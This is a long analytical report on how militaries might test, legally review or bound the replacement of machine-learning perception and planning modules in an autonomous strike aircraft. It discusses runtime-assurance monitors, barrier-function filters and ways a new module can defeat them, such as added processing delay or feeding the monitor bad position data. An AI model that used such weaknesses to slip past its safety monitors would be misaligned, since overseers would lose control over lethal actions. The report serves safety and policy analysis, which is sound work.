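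To remove these obstacles, the memorandum creates a "Barrier Removal Board" under the under secretary for research and engineering. The board meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute or refer problems to more senior officials. Read literally, this power covers both the senior review and the tests after a change, since no statute requires either. But the memorandum never mentions Directive 3000.09, which lets only the deputy secretary waive the senior review, so a program that asked the board for that waiver would expose a conflict between two Pentagon policies. The directive provides no waiver for the tests, but the board may be able to grant one.

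The memorandum's general judgment is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth didn't define the word or estimate either risk. The judgment is easy to defend for a chatbot that drafts reports, because its user can discard a bad draft. For the example aircraft, imperfect alignment could mean a missile fired at a bus, and a general statement about AI can't settle how many such attacks would be worth accepting for a faster update.

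### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) supports speed, but with more conditions. President Trump ordered national security agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and gave them 120 days to revise their procurement so they could quickly adopt advanced models from several vendors. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the order as a shift from putting caution first to putting speed first.

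The same order requires "rigorous" security and functionality measures, including testing and evaluation. AI systems must also be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The order defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. A vendor could not meet this standard for a replacement module just by showing good results on images of the opponent's latest camouflage. But controllability includes the ability to take corrective action, which favours fast replacement because correcting a learned module often means retraining it.

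The order also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The perception vendor therefore could not send a retrained network to the aircraft on its own. The order called for standard methods of testing national security AI, including methods for sustaining it in service, within 120 days, or by October 3. Supporters of fast replacement can cite the order only against unnecessary tests, and it does not specify which tests are unnecessary.

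### When the replacement is worse

One objection to fast replacement is that the new module can be worse than the decayed one. A perception module retrained to recognise launchers under new netting might also start to mistake covered market stalls for launchers. The January memorandum proposes learning from use by putting AI in operators' hands, gathering feedback "within days not years", and pushing out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Crews would then notice a bad update, and the vendor would correct it, before it did much harm.

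Supporters also want faster tests, for example through accredited test pipelines. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, cites an "urgent need" for testing to adapt to complex software in its *2025 Annual Report*. The Department of the Air Force (2026) promises validation "built for the speed of AI" in its AI strategy. Neither statement requires weaker tests. Some testing will still take time, though, and commanders have to decide what to fly in the meantime.

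An invented example shows when it is worth testing a fix before fielding it. Suppose the fleet makes 50 attacks a week, and the current module picks the wrong target in 4% of them. A good fix would lower this to 1%, and a bad one would raise it to 10%. Six weeks of testing would reliably show whether the fix is good or bad. If it is good, waiting for the test causes nine extra wrong attacks (3% of the 300 made in that time). If it is bad, fielding it at once causes three extra wrong attacks every week until crews notice and restore the old version.

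| Weeks until crews notice a bad fix | Extra wrong attacks from a bad fix | Fielding at once causes fewer wrong attacks if the share of bad fixes is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 6 | 18 | 33% |
| 24 | 72 | 11% |

If feedback arrives in a week, skipping the test is better even if most fixes are bad. If it takes 24 weeks, skipping the test is better only if fewer than one fix in nine is bad. The comparison assumes that commanders keep flying the faulty version during the test. If they ground the aircraft instead, they lose missions while they wait, but the faulty version makes no wrong attacks.

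Feedback within days is realistic for software whose users see every result, but much harder to get from an aircraft that searches a distant area under jamming and may lose its link to the operator before the missile hits. Even with Excalibur, whose crews knew exactly where they had aimed, so many impacts went unobserved that the true hit rate remained uncertain. A program that relied on feedback to catch bad modules would have to record what each missile struck. The January memorandum calls for measures of deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but not for a count of wrong targets.

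## The case for treating a major replacement as a new system

Limited retesting works only if engineers can tell in advance which test results a new module leaves valid. Many operational testers and safety engineers doubt this is possible, at least for the modules that decide what to attack. Specialists in the law of war separately object that a new module can lead the weapon to attack things its legal reviewers never considered. Both groups want programs to treat an aircraft with a new perception or planning module much like a new weapon, by testing the whole aircraft and repeating the legal review.

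### Safety as a property of the whole system

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson made the best-known version of the safety engineers' argument in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats safety as an emergent property, one that arises from how parts interact with each other, their operators and their surroundings. Nobody can tell whether a nuclear plant is safe by examining one valve, and calling the valve safe means little without knowing what depends on it. An engineer can, however, measure the valve's reliability on a test bench by recording how often it sticks.

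One of Leveson's examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. According to the investigators' most likely explanation, the lander's legs jolted as they unfolded during the descent, and their sensors briefly signalled touchdown, so the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The legs and the software both worked as designed. Engineers knew that the legs could produce a false signal, but the software's requirements didn't mention it.

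The perception module with inflated scores poses the same problem. On a surveillance drone whose analysts check every report, its errors would waste some of the analysts' time, but they would cause the example aircraft to fire missiles at buses. The module could make the same errors on both, so testing it alone can't establish whether it is safe.

In *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, Tate and Sparrow (2018) of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, applied similar reasoning to military autonomy. They pointed out that a bridge designer can calculate the load a bridge will carry before it is built, so tests only need to confirm that the builders followed the design. Engineers have no comparable theory for autonomous systems. Even if they know the algorithm, the training data and the decision rules, they can't predict how well the system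 will perform. Testers normally use statistics to estimate performance between tested conditions, but to do so they must know which conditions matter and have reason to expect performance to change smoothly between them.

Faults are also hard to trace to one module. If a system sometimes fails to report a threat, the sensors may have missed it, the perception module may have misidentified it, or later software may have classified it as unimportant. Even after a correct diagnosis, it may be unclear which module to change, because two modules can each meet their specifications and still fail together. This is a problem for a program with four vendors, each of which can show that its own module met its specifications.

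Tate and Sparrow suggested that the evidence for fielding a system might have to include its entire test history, including the failures that testers found and developers fixed. A new vendor's planner would have no such history in the example aircraft. But Tate and Sparrow also wanted testers to accumulate evidence continuously rather than rely on one convincing test at the end of development. A program that started from nothing with each new module would discard much of that evidence.

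Machine-learning engineers have a maxim for this problem, "changing anything changes everything", which D. Sculley and colleagues at Google popularised in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). A learned model mixes its inputs, so if one input's behaviour changes and engineers retrain the model, the weights it gives to all the others may change too. Sculley and colleagues also warned that improving one model in a group can make the group less accurate if the improved model's remaining errors coincide more often with those of the others.

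The maxim is based on experience with Google's products, not on an experiment, and it fits some modules better than others. The example aircraft's planner applies written rules, so it isn't retrained when the perception module changes, but the new module's scores still affect its decisions. "Everything" is an exaggeration for a system with a well-protected flight controller, but only a slight one for the chain from camera to missile.

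### Ariane 5

The classic case of a trusted module failing in a new system is the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, on June 4, 1996. The units that measured the rocket's motion ran software carried over from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The official inquiry, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, reconstructed what happened:

1. One routine aligned the measuring unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, because this made it easier to restart a countdown interrupted at the last moment. Ariane 5 had no use for the routine after lift-off, but engineers left it running.
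2. The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a format that could hold nothing above 32,767. Engineers had protected four of seven such conversions against larger values. They left this one unprotected to limit the computer's workload, having reasoned that on Ariane 4 the number could not grow that large.
3. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast. Some 30 seconds after lift-off the number exceeded the limit and the backup unit shut down. The main unit, which ran identical software, shut down a fraction of a second later.
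4. The main unit then sent out diagnostic data. The flight computer read it as real measurements and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned so sharply that the airflow began to tear it apart, and it destroyed itself along with its four scientific satellites.

The engineers had not included Ariane 5's trajectory in the unit's requirements. They tested the whole system with a simulation in place of the real unit, partly because they considered the unit already qualified. The inquiry concluded that a test with a realistic trajectory would have exposed the fault.

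Ariane 5 shows that a module's good record depends on conditions that its users may have forgotten. It is weaker evidence for repeating every test and approval, since one well-chosen simulation with the real unit would have exposed the fault. The rocket's engineers put an old module into a new vehicle, whereas in the aircraft example the Air Force wants to put new modules into an old one. Either change can break an assumption about one part that was built into another.

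The comparison with learned modules is less exact. Ariane's hidden assumption was a limit on one number, which an engineer could have written into the interface and checked automatically. A perception module depends on new images resembling its training images, and no single number marks the point at which netting or dust makes an image too unfamiliar. Ariane's software also stopped when the number exceeded its limit, whereas a neural network given an unfamiliar image usually produces an ordinary-looking score, so its failure can be harder to notice. The Ariane case therefore supports testing a learned module inside the whole system, but it gives little help in choosing the tests.

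### Why lawyers would review the weapon again

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't mention modified weapons, so whether a party must review one under Article 36 depends on whether it counts as new. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a broad view. Its 2006 guide to legal reviews covers existing weapons whose modification alters their function, as well as weapons modified after passing a review.

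The United States never ratified the protocol, but it has reviewed new weapons under Pentagon policy since 1974, three years before the treaty existed.

For most weapons, a software update gives lawyers little to reconsider. When they review a rifle, they can leave the choice of target to the soldier. In an autonomous weapon, software makes part of that choice, so the legal review covers the module that distinguishes launchers from buses. If a new module raised the example aircraft's share of wrong targets from 3% to 15%, the aircraft would not automatically become unlawful, because the law of war sets no maximum. But lawyers who approved the aircraft on evidence of a 3% share have not assessed whether it would be lawful at 15%.

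A weapon that continues to learn after fielding makes the problem worse, because it can change without anyone deciding to modify it. In *Article 36 Reviews* (2017), Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warned that such a weapon might stop behaving as it did when lawyers examined it, and would then need further review. The ICRC went further in 2021 and called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Its background paper gives learning that alters targeting during use as an example of the danger. The example aircraft avoids this problem as long as its networks stay fixed between updates.

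Human Rights Watch puts less trust in reviews. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, with binding rules for the rest. Its assessment of the 2023 directive suggested that requiring a new senior review of substantially modified weapons might address an old complaint that armed drones had escaped proper review because the first versions carried only cameras. It still called the directive inadequate and asked the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and limit waivers. It made no separate proposal for weapons that learn after fielding.

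Human Rights Watch also found that the 2023 directive changed the definition of an unintended engagement, which affects how a program would judge a new module. The 2012 directive defined it as the use of force that damages people or objects operators did not mean to target. The 2023 version covers force used "against" such people or objects. Suppose a new planner attacks the same launchers as the old one, but more often when they are parked beside houses. The houses would suffer more damage, but on a literal reading of the new definition, the number of unintended engagements would not rise. A Pentagon official told civil society groups that the new wording was meant to broaden the definition, but a program that counted only wrong targets would still miss the extra damage.

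### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. A UN group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS (for "lethal autonomous weapons systems"), spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) contains two provisions that bear directly on replaced modules. Under the first, states should review compliance with the law of war for any modification with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Under the second, they should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

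Under this draft, the example aircraft would not be allowed to learn on its own in flight to treat radars as targets. If a vendor retrained the perception module on the ground, people would be making the change, so the clause on modifications would apply instead. Because that clause includes expected effects, it would also cover the planner that attacks launchers beside houses.

At the group's last session, from August 31 to September 4, 2026, delegates disagreed over the word "substantial" in the clause on modifications. The automatic transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) show the United Kingdom proposing "material impact" as a standard more familiar to legal reviewers. Mozambique also preferred "material", and Mexico shared other delegations' concerns about "substantial". Some states wanted to delete the clause. Ukraine, which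 is fighting a war in which both sides constantly update their weapons, called the clause "an important safeguard".

The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4. Shortly before, Turkey, which is not a party to the protocol, told the meeting it read the paragraph on legal reviews as binding each state only to its existing obligations. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. IBTimes UK's *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reported that the deletions included a requirement for predictable systems. The chair's summary of the final report refers to measures across a weapon's life cycle but doesn't mention modifications, so the 2025 wording is best read as a draft that states have not agreed to.

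The ICRC (2026) had urged states to keep all the draft's elements and negotiate a binding agreement in 2027. On November 21, 2026, the convention's members agreed only to start developing an international instrument over the next two years, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). A majority had favoured binding rules, but every decision needed consensus. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the text was weakened overnight. "Negotiate" became "elaborate" after Russia objected, a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed, and delegates left open whether the instrument would be binding.

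The Geneva decision therefore creates no duty to review a replaced module. Parties to Additional Protocol I must still apply Article 36, and American programs must follow Pentagon policy.

### Which changes are material?

Fully reviewing every update would leave known faults in service during the review. The example aircraft might need 24 replacements a year, which would also leave reviewers little time to study any one of them closely.

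The usual reply is that only material changes should trigger a full review. A new planner would need one, but a module that compresses archived video could be approved quickly. The British proposal in Geneva and the Pentagon's "substantially differ" test both take this approach, but neither includes a measure of how large a change must be. It is therefore unclear whether a retrained network, the hardest case, would need a full review.

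A program could try several rules. The table applies four of them to three invented updates:

| Rule for calling a change material | Retraining that leaves every attack decision the same | Retraining that inflates the scores | Adding radars to the planner's permitted targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the network's stored numbers change | Material | Material | Not material |
| Overall accuracy falls by two percentage points | Not material | Not material, if it finds enough extra launchers | Not material |
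| The intended targets change | Not material | Not material | Material |
| More than 1% of attack decisions change in recorded scenes | Not material | Material, if the recordings contain enough false targets | Material, if the recordings contain enough radars |

Counting changed numbers is the least useful rule, because an engineer can rearrange a network's units and their connections so that most of the stored numbers change places while every output stays the same. The rule based on intended targets suits lawyers, who can read a list of permitted targets, but it misses a network that has begun to classify buses as launchers. Comparing attack decisions comes closest to what both testers and lawyers care about, but it also has difficulties.

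The result depends on the recordings, so whoever chooses them largely decides whether an update counts as material. Suppose a retrained module changes the attack decision in 10% of scenes that contain a bus and in no scenes without one. If buses appear in 1% of the recorded scenes, 0.1% of all decisions change and the update is not material. If the recordings come from a town where buses appear in 30% of scenes, 3% of decisions change and the same update needs a full review.

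A rule that counts every changed decision also penalises good fixes. A module retrained to detect launchers under new netting is supposed to change decisions, and the better it works, the more it changes. The program could count only the changes for the worse, but then someone has to establish what each object was and decide how many missed launchers are as bad as one attack on a bus. That second decision is a judgment for commanders and lawyers more than for engineers.

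The program must test a new module to find out whether the change is material. It can start with a quick automated comparison of the new module and the old one, then do a full review if the comparison finds enough differences. The quick comparison is then the most important test, because an update that passes it gets no other.

Small changes can also add up. If each of twelve monthly updates changes 0.9% of attack decisions, none is material under the 1% rule. By the end of the year, the aircraft could differ from the version officials reviewed in as many as 10.8% of its attack decisions. The program can prevent this by comparing each update with the last version that had a full review, rather than the previous month's version. But the second update could then exceed the limit, and the program would face a full review every other month.

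## The case for certifying a fixed safety boundary

A program that must fully review every large change to a learned module can try to make those changes less dangerous. Some control engineers would put most of the certification effort into a small monitor and a simple backup controller that stay the same for years. A new planning module could fly the aircraft until it gave a command that would break a fixed limit, such as a minimum altitude. The monitor would then switch control to the backup. A faulty module might still ruin the mission, but it could not take the aircraft past the limit, so the program would need less evidence about each replacement.

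### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, the best-known design of this kind, specifically for upgrades. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described a factory whose manager refused to install a proven improvement because the last attempt to change the control software had stopped production. They wanted engineers to be able to replace modules in a running system "in spite of errors in the new modules".

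The usual protection against computer faults was to run the same software on several computers and follow the majority. Sha and colleagues pointed out that this makes upgrades either useless or risky. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it, however good the new version is. If they upgrade two, the system follows the new version even when it has a bug.

Simplex uses a complex controller and a simple one. They can give different commands, but both must keep the system within the same safety limits. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explained the principle with a sorting problem. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove it for a faster one. They can run the fast program first and use a small, proven checker to confirm that the list is in order and that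 no item has changed. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the result is always correct no matter how the first sort is done, even by hand.

Flight commands are harder to check, because often no one can establish whether a command to bank left is the right one. A Simplex monitor therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still recover after the command, and lets the command through if it could. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has complex flight control software written for it and a secondary controller based on the Boeing 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years. The complex software should keep the aircraft in conditions that the older design can handle. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the same idea to a machine used in semiconductor manufacturing.

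### Monitor, switch, backup and return

Engineers now usually call such designs runtime assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out the general method. If the example aircraft were approaching a no-fly line, it would work like this:

1. The monitor takes the aircraft's position, speed and heading, along with the planner's next command. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it obeyed that command briefly and then made the backup turn.
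2. If the whole path stays on the permitted side of the line, the switch passes the command on unchanged. Otherwise it blocks the command and activates the backup.
3. The backup makes a fixed manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance, here a level turn away from the line.
4. The planner gets control back. In an "unlatched" design this happens as soon as the danger has passed, which can cause rapid switching back and forth. A "latched" design waits for a separate condition, such as a safe heading or an operator's consent.

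The monitor has to look ahead because a vehicle's breach of a limit can become unavoidable before it happens. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall. The car has not hit the wall but can no longer avoid it.

None of the steps depends on how the planner chooses its commands, so Hobbs and colleagues argue that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller. They add that engineers still need some confidence in that controller, even with runtime assurance.

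The standards organisation ASTM has made the method a standard for uncrewed aircraft, F3269. As Hobbs and colleagues describe it, the standard allows several backups, such as separate ones for terrain, other aircraft and no-fly zones. Its second edition also allows designs that adjust commands instead of switching controllers. Several backups can conflict. If the aircraft is about to hit a hill and cross a no-fly line, a system that deals with the most urgent danger first may avoid the hill by crossing the line. A single system that considers both limits can look for a better manoeuvre, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

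Some designs don't need a verified backup. In Black-Box Simplex (Mehmood et al., 2021), the backup controller proposes a sequence of commands, and the monitor checks the sequence during operation. If a new sequence fails, the aircraft can follow the last one that passed. A weapons program could then replace both the backup and the planner, and only the monitor would have to stay fixed.

### Turning away from a no-fly line

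Suppose the example aircraft is flying at 200 metres per second straight at a no-fly line, and its backup is a level turn at 60 degrees of bank. The radius of a level turn is the speed squared, divided by the acceleration of gravity times the tangent of the bank angle:

200² ÷ (9.81 × 1.73) ≈ 2,350 metres

The aircraft gets one turn radius, 2.35 km, closer to the line before it is flying parallel to it. If the computer and the controls take one second to respond, it covers another 0.2 km before the turn begins. The backup must therefore take over about 2.55 km from the line.

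A switch at the last safe moment is abrupt. Other designs limit the planner's commands gradually by using a barrier function, h(x), where x stands for the aircraft's state (its position, speed, heading and so on). Engineers choose the function so that the safe states are those where h(x) is at least 0. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that engineers choose. As h gets closer to zero, it may fall only more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. An aircraft that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one, provided that the mathematical model is accurate and the aircraft can always carry out at least one of the allowed commands.

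For the no-fly line, h can be the spare distance, meaning the distance to the line minus the distance the aircraft would need to turn away. Flying straight at the line uses up 200 metres of spare distance every second. If α is 0.1 per second, the condition has these effects:

| Spare distance (h) | Fastest permitted fall in h | Aircraft flying straight at the line |
|---|---|---|
| 3 km | 300 m/s | May continue |
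| 2 km | 200 m/s | May continue, but is at the limit |
| 1 km | 100 m/s | Must turn at half its maximum rate or faster |
| 0 | 0 | Must turn at its maximum rate |

Doubling α to 0.2 would let the planner fly straight until the spare distance was 1 km, but the turn would then have to tighten faster.

### A slower computer

Now suppose the perception vendor delivers a larger neural network that finds more launchers but needs much more processing time. Because the network shares a computer with the monitor, the delay before the backup starts its turn rises from one second to three. The backup still takes over at 2.55 km, but the aircraft flies 600 metres before it starts to turn. That leaves 1.95 km for a turn that needs 2.35 km, so the aircraft crosses the line by about 400 metres and spends about 14 seconds on the wrong side.

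The monitor, the backup and the planner are unchanged. The new perception module might also pass its conformance test, since its messages could still arrive within the permitted time. But the replacement has broken one of Sha's three conditions for such designs, that the simple controller must run on time. The other two are that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, and that this controller works correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for.

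The program could move the takeover point to 2.95 km, but that would change the boundary that was supposed to stay fixed. It could also have chosen 3 km from the start, which would cover delays of up to 3.2 seconds but close another 450 metres of airspace to the planner. A better solution is to run the monitor and backup on separate hardware. Sha proposed a dedicated chip for the trusted controller, so that faults in the operating system could not affect it. On a shared computer, the program would have to measure each new module's processing load, but this is much less work than retesting the whole aircraft.

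### Collision avoidance on the F-16

The best operational evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing on F-16 fighters in 2014. It predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery manoeuvre and compares that path with a digital terrain map. When the path is about to meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

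In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it, less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, lists 12 saves and 13 pilots, perhaps because it is more recent. DefenceTalk reported that between 1992 and 2004, before the system existed, the Air Force had 34 F-16 accidents of the kind it is designed to prevent, with 24 deaths.

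This record is relevant to replaceable modules because an F-16 pilot, like an AI module, is a complex controller that no engineer can verify. The Air Force can change pilots every day without recertifying Auto GCAS. But pilots have years of training and seldom fly at the ground, whereas a faulty planner might do so on every flight. Auto GCAS also protects only against flying a working aircraft into the ground, which AFRL says causes 75% of F-16 deaths. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these, but the other quarter of F-16 deaths have causes it does not address.

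The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. During development, one pilot predicted that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, researchers tested how late the system could wait by having pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided the system should act only in the last 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible.

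The Robotarium, a research laboratory also described by Hobbs and colleagues, is a closer example of frequent software replacement. Users send it their own code over the internet to control a group of small robots. A barrier-function filter changes any command that would make the robots collide, so the staff don't verify each program. The robots move on a flat floor under motion-tracking cameras, so the filter gets much better information than an aircraft in combat would.

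### Tests on the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the Air Force modified to test experimental flight software, including software that flies the aircraft on its own. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a safety filter on the X-62A during five flights in September 2024. The filter enforced a no-fly line, an altitude range of 18,700 to 22,700 feet and a load range of 0.2 to 4 g. As the aircraft neared a boundary, the filter mixed the pilot's commands with a growing share of commands from a backup maneuver, a level turn like the one in the example.

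The filter passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed within the altitude range and behind the line, but it exceeded the load limits by fractions of a g because the real controls behaved in more complex ways than the model. It also bobbed when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and the filter sometimes intervened earlier than necessary.

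These results are encouraging, though a filter that failed one test in ten would still have about a 23% chance of passing 14 in a row. The filter's model also left out wind. In the earlier example, a 20 m/s tailwind would carry the aircraft about 400 metres closer to the line during the turn, as much as the slow computer did.

Singletary and colleagues used a human pilot, so their flights did not test the filter with a learned controller. Learned controllers have flown the X-62A in other work. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one team trained a new type of neural network to fly the aircraft within six months, while training in an earlier air-combat program could take years. The paper also notes that the X-62A does not include real-world sensors or uncooperative opponents. A successful flight therefore shows little about whether a boundary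 would hold when an opponent is jamming the sensors.

Researchers have combined learned controllers with safety filters in simulation. In *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026), a filter capped how far a learned controller could move the control surfaces of a simulated F-18. The combined system had the best overall results in recovering the aircraft from dangerous attitudes. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) restricted a learning controller to actions from which the aircraft could still recover. The study used a simplified model of the aircraft and left model uncertainty to future work.

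### When the monitor trusts the new module

Even with its own processor, a monitor can only be as accurate as its inputs. If a new navigation module calculates that the aircraft is 500 metres farther from the no-fly line than it is, the backup takes over 500 metres too late. Auto GCAS uses satellite positioning and a terrain database, according to AFRL, so it also depends on the accuracy of its inputs.

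The usual remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors, which the replacement cannot affect. The example aircraft could use a separate inertial unit to enforce the no-fly line and a radar altimeter to enforce its minimum height. These sensors may be less accurate, though. If the inertial unit's error could reach 1 km by the end of a flight, the backup would have to take over 1 km farther from the line. Auto GCAS also checks its own inputs and does not act when a system it relies on has failed, because a pull-up based on a wrong attitude reading could fly the aircraft into the ground.

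Independence is harder to achieve for perception. Suppose the program adds a second detector, trained by another company, and allows an attack only when both detectors report a launcher. If the second detector rejects half of the false targets and a tenth of the real launchers that the overconfident module reports, the share of false targets falls from 15% to about 9%, still three times the old module's 3%. The benefit would be smaller if both networks had learned from similar images and confused the same buses with launchers. The second detector would also become outdated as opponents changed their camouflage, so the program could not leave it unchanged for years.

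### No formula for a lawful target

A no-fly line works as a boundary because its barrier function depends only on quantities the aircraft can measure, such as position and speed. No instrument measures whether an object is a lawful target, because that depends on what the object is, how people are using it, who is nearby and how much military advantage the attack would bring. A program could define the barrier function h as the launcher score minus 0.90, but then the boundary would depend entirely on the module it was supposed to check. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook endorses runtime assurance but warns that even physical safety boundaries can be hard to define when they involve many variables.

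The aircraft has a suitable backup action because it can hold its fire, which would not be a safe backup for a ship's gun facing an incoming missile. But it lacks a reliable rule for when to hold fire. Simplex can allow a doubtful flight command because the backup can correct the result, but the example aircraft cannot stop a missile that is about to hit a bus.

Supporters can reply that a fixed boundary can still limit the damage from a wrong decision. A simple lock on the weapon release could check that the time is within the permitted window and that the aim point is inside the search area. These checks need only a clock and a trusted position. The two missiles on board also limit the aircraft to two wrong attacks per flight. A limit on target types is weaker, because the lock can reject an object labelled "radar" but cannot check whether the label is correct.

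A well-chosen search area can reduce the share of false targets as well as limit the damage. Suppose a module detects nine out of ten launchers and mistakes one bus in 100 for a launcher. In an area with 10 launchers and 200 buses, it would report nine launchers and two buses on average, so about 18% of its targets would be false. With the same 10 launchers but only 10 buses, the share would be about 1%. The commander can lower the risk by choosing the second area, but needs to know where the buses are, and traffic can change after the aircraft takes off.

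### Safe but useless

A boundary can also make a bad module harmless without making it useful. The example aircraft takes about 37 seconds to turn all the way around at 60 degrees of bank. If a new planner heads for the no-fly line every five minutes, these turns take up about 12% of the flight. If it does so every minute, they take up more than 60%, leaving the aircraft little time to search for launchers.

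The program therefore still needs evidence that a new planner can do its job. Testers can get some of it by running the old and new planners through simulated missions and comparing how often the backup takes over from each. Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring the number of takeovers and how much each one changes the controls. They also warn that runtime assurance adds cost, parts that can fail and new ways for an attacker to get in, so it makes little sense where a simple controller would be good enough.

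### Asking the operator

A human operator can make judgments that no formula captures. The weapon lock would stay closed until the operator had looked at the proposed target and approved the attack. This check would be the same whichever vendor supplied the perception module, as long as the operator saw the camera image and not just the label "launcher, 0.93".

Consent requires a working link, however, so an opponent could prevent every attack by jamming the link. Letting the aircraft attack without consent when it loses contact would remove the protection in the conditions where its sensors are also most likely to be jammed. The module's quality still matters too, because an operator would have little time to examine each proposed target if the module proposed 20 buses for every launcher.

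## The case for approving the update process in advance

A fixed boundary or a human operator can stop some bad attacks, but the program still has to decide whether each new perception module is good enough to use. Officials could settle much of that decision ahead of time by approving a plan that lists the changes a program may make and the tests each change must pass. If a replacement stayed within the plan, the program could field it without asking them again. US regulators already approve plans like this for medical devices that use AI.

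### What a plan would contain

A plan for the example aircraft's perception module might work like this:

1. The plan lists the permitted changes. The vendor may retrain the network on new images of mobile missile launchers, including launchers under new camouflage. It may not add a target type, switch to another sensor or change the attack rule.
2. Officials fix the acceptance tests before the vendor starts retraining. For instance, at least 97 of every 100 objects that the new module scores above 0.90 must be launchers, and it must find at least as many launchers as the old module.
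3. The tests run on an accredited pipeline, a set of simulators, recorded flights and laboratory copies of the aircraft's computers. Officials have already checked this equipment, so nobody has to argue about it again for each update.
4. The program releases the module in stages. At first it runs silently beside the old one, and the planner ignores its output. Then a few aircraft use it, and finally the whole fleet.
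5. The program monitors what the aircraft attack and compares the results with limits set in the plan.
6. If the results breach a limit, crews go back to the old version, which stays on board.

Staged release limits the harm from a bad module but slows its discovery. Suppose again that the fleet makes 50 attacks a week, and that the old module picks the wrong target in 4% of them and a bad replacement in 10%. If only a tenth of the fleet uses the replacement, it causes 0.3 extra wrong attacks a week instead of three. But those aircraft make only five attacks a week, so crews would see about one wrong attack every two weeks with the bad module and one every five weeks with the old one, a difference that is hard to detect quickly. The silent stage produces evidence much faster because a perception module labels many objects for every attack, though someone still has to establish what those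 objects were.

### Change plans for medical devices

The maker of a medical device normally needs new authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule works better for a device that rarely changes than for one whose maker wants to retrain it often. The FDA proposed "predetermined change control plans" in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The maker submits the plan with the device, and the FDA authorizes them together.

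The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the FDA kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but it is based on a law that is.

The "description of modifications" lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the maker expects afterwards. It also states how often updates will come and whether every device gets the same one. The FDA recommends that makers include only a limited number of specific changes that they can test. It will consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests that makers set boundaries on those updates.

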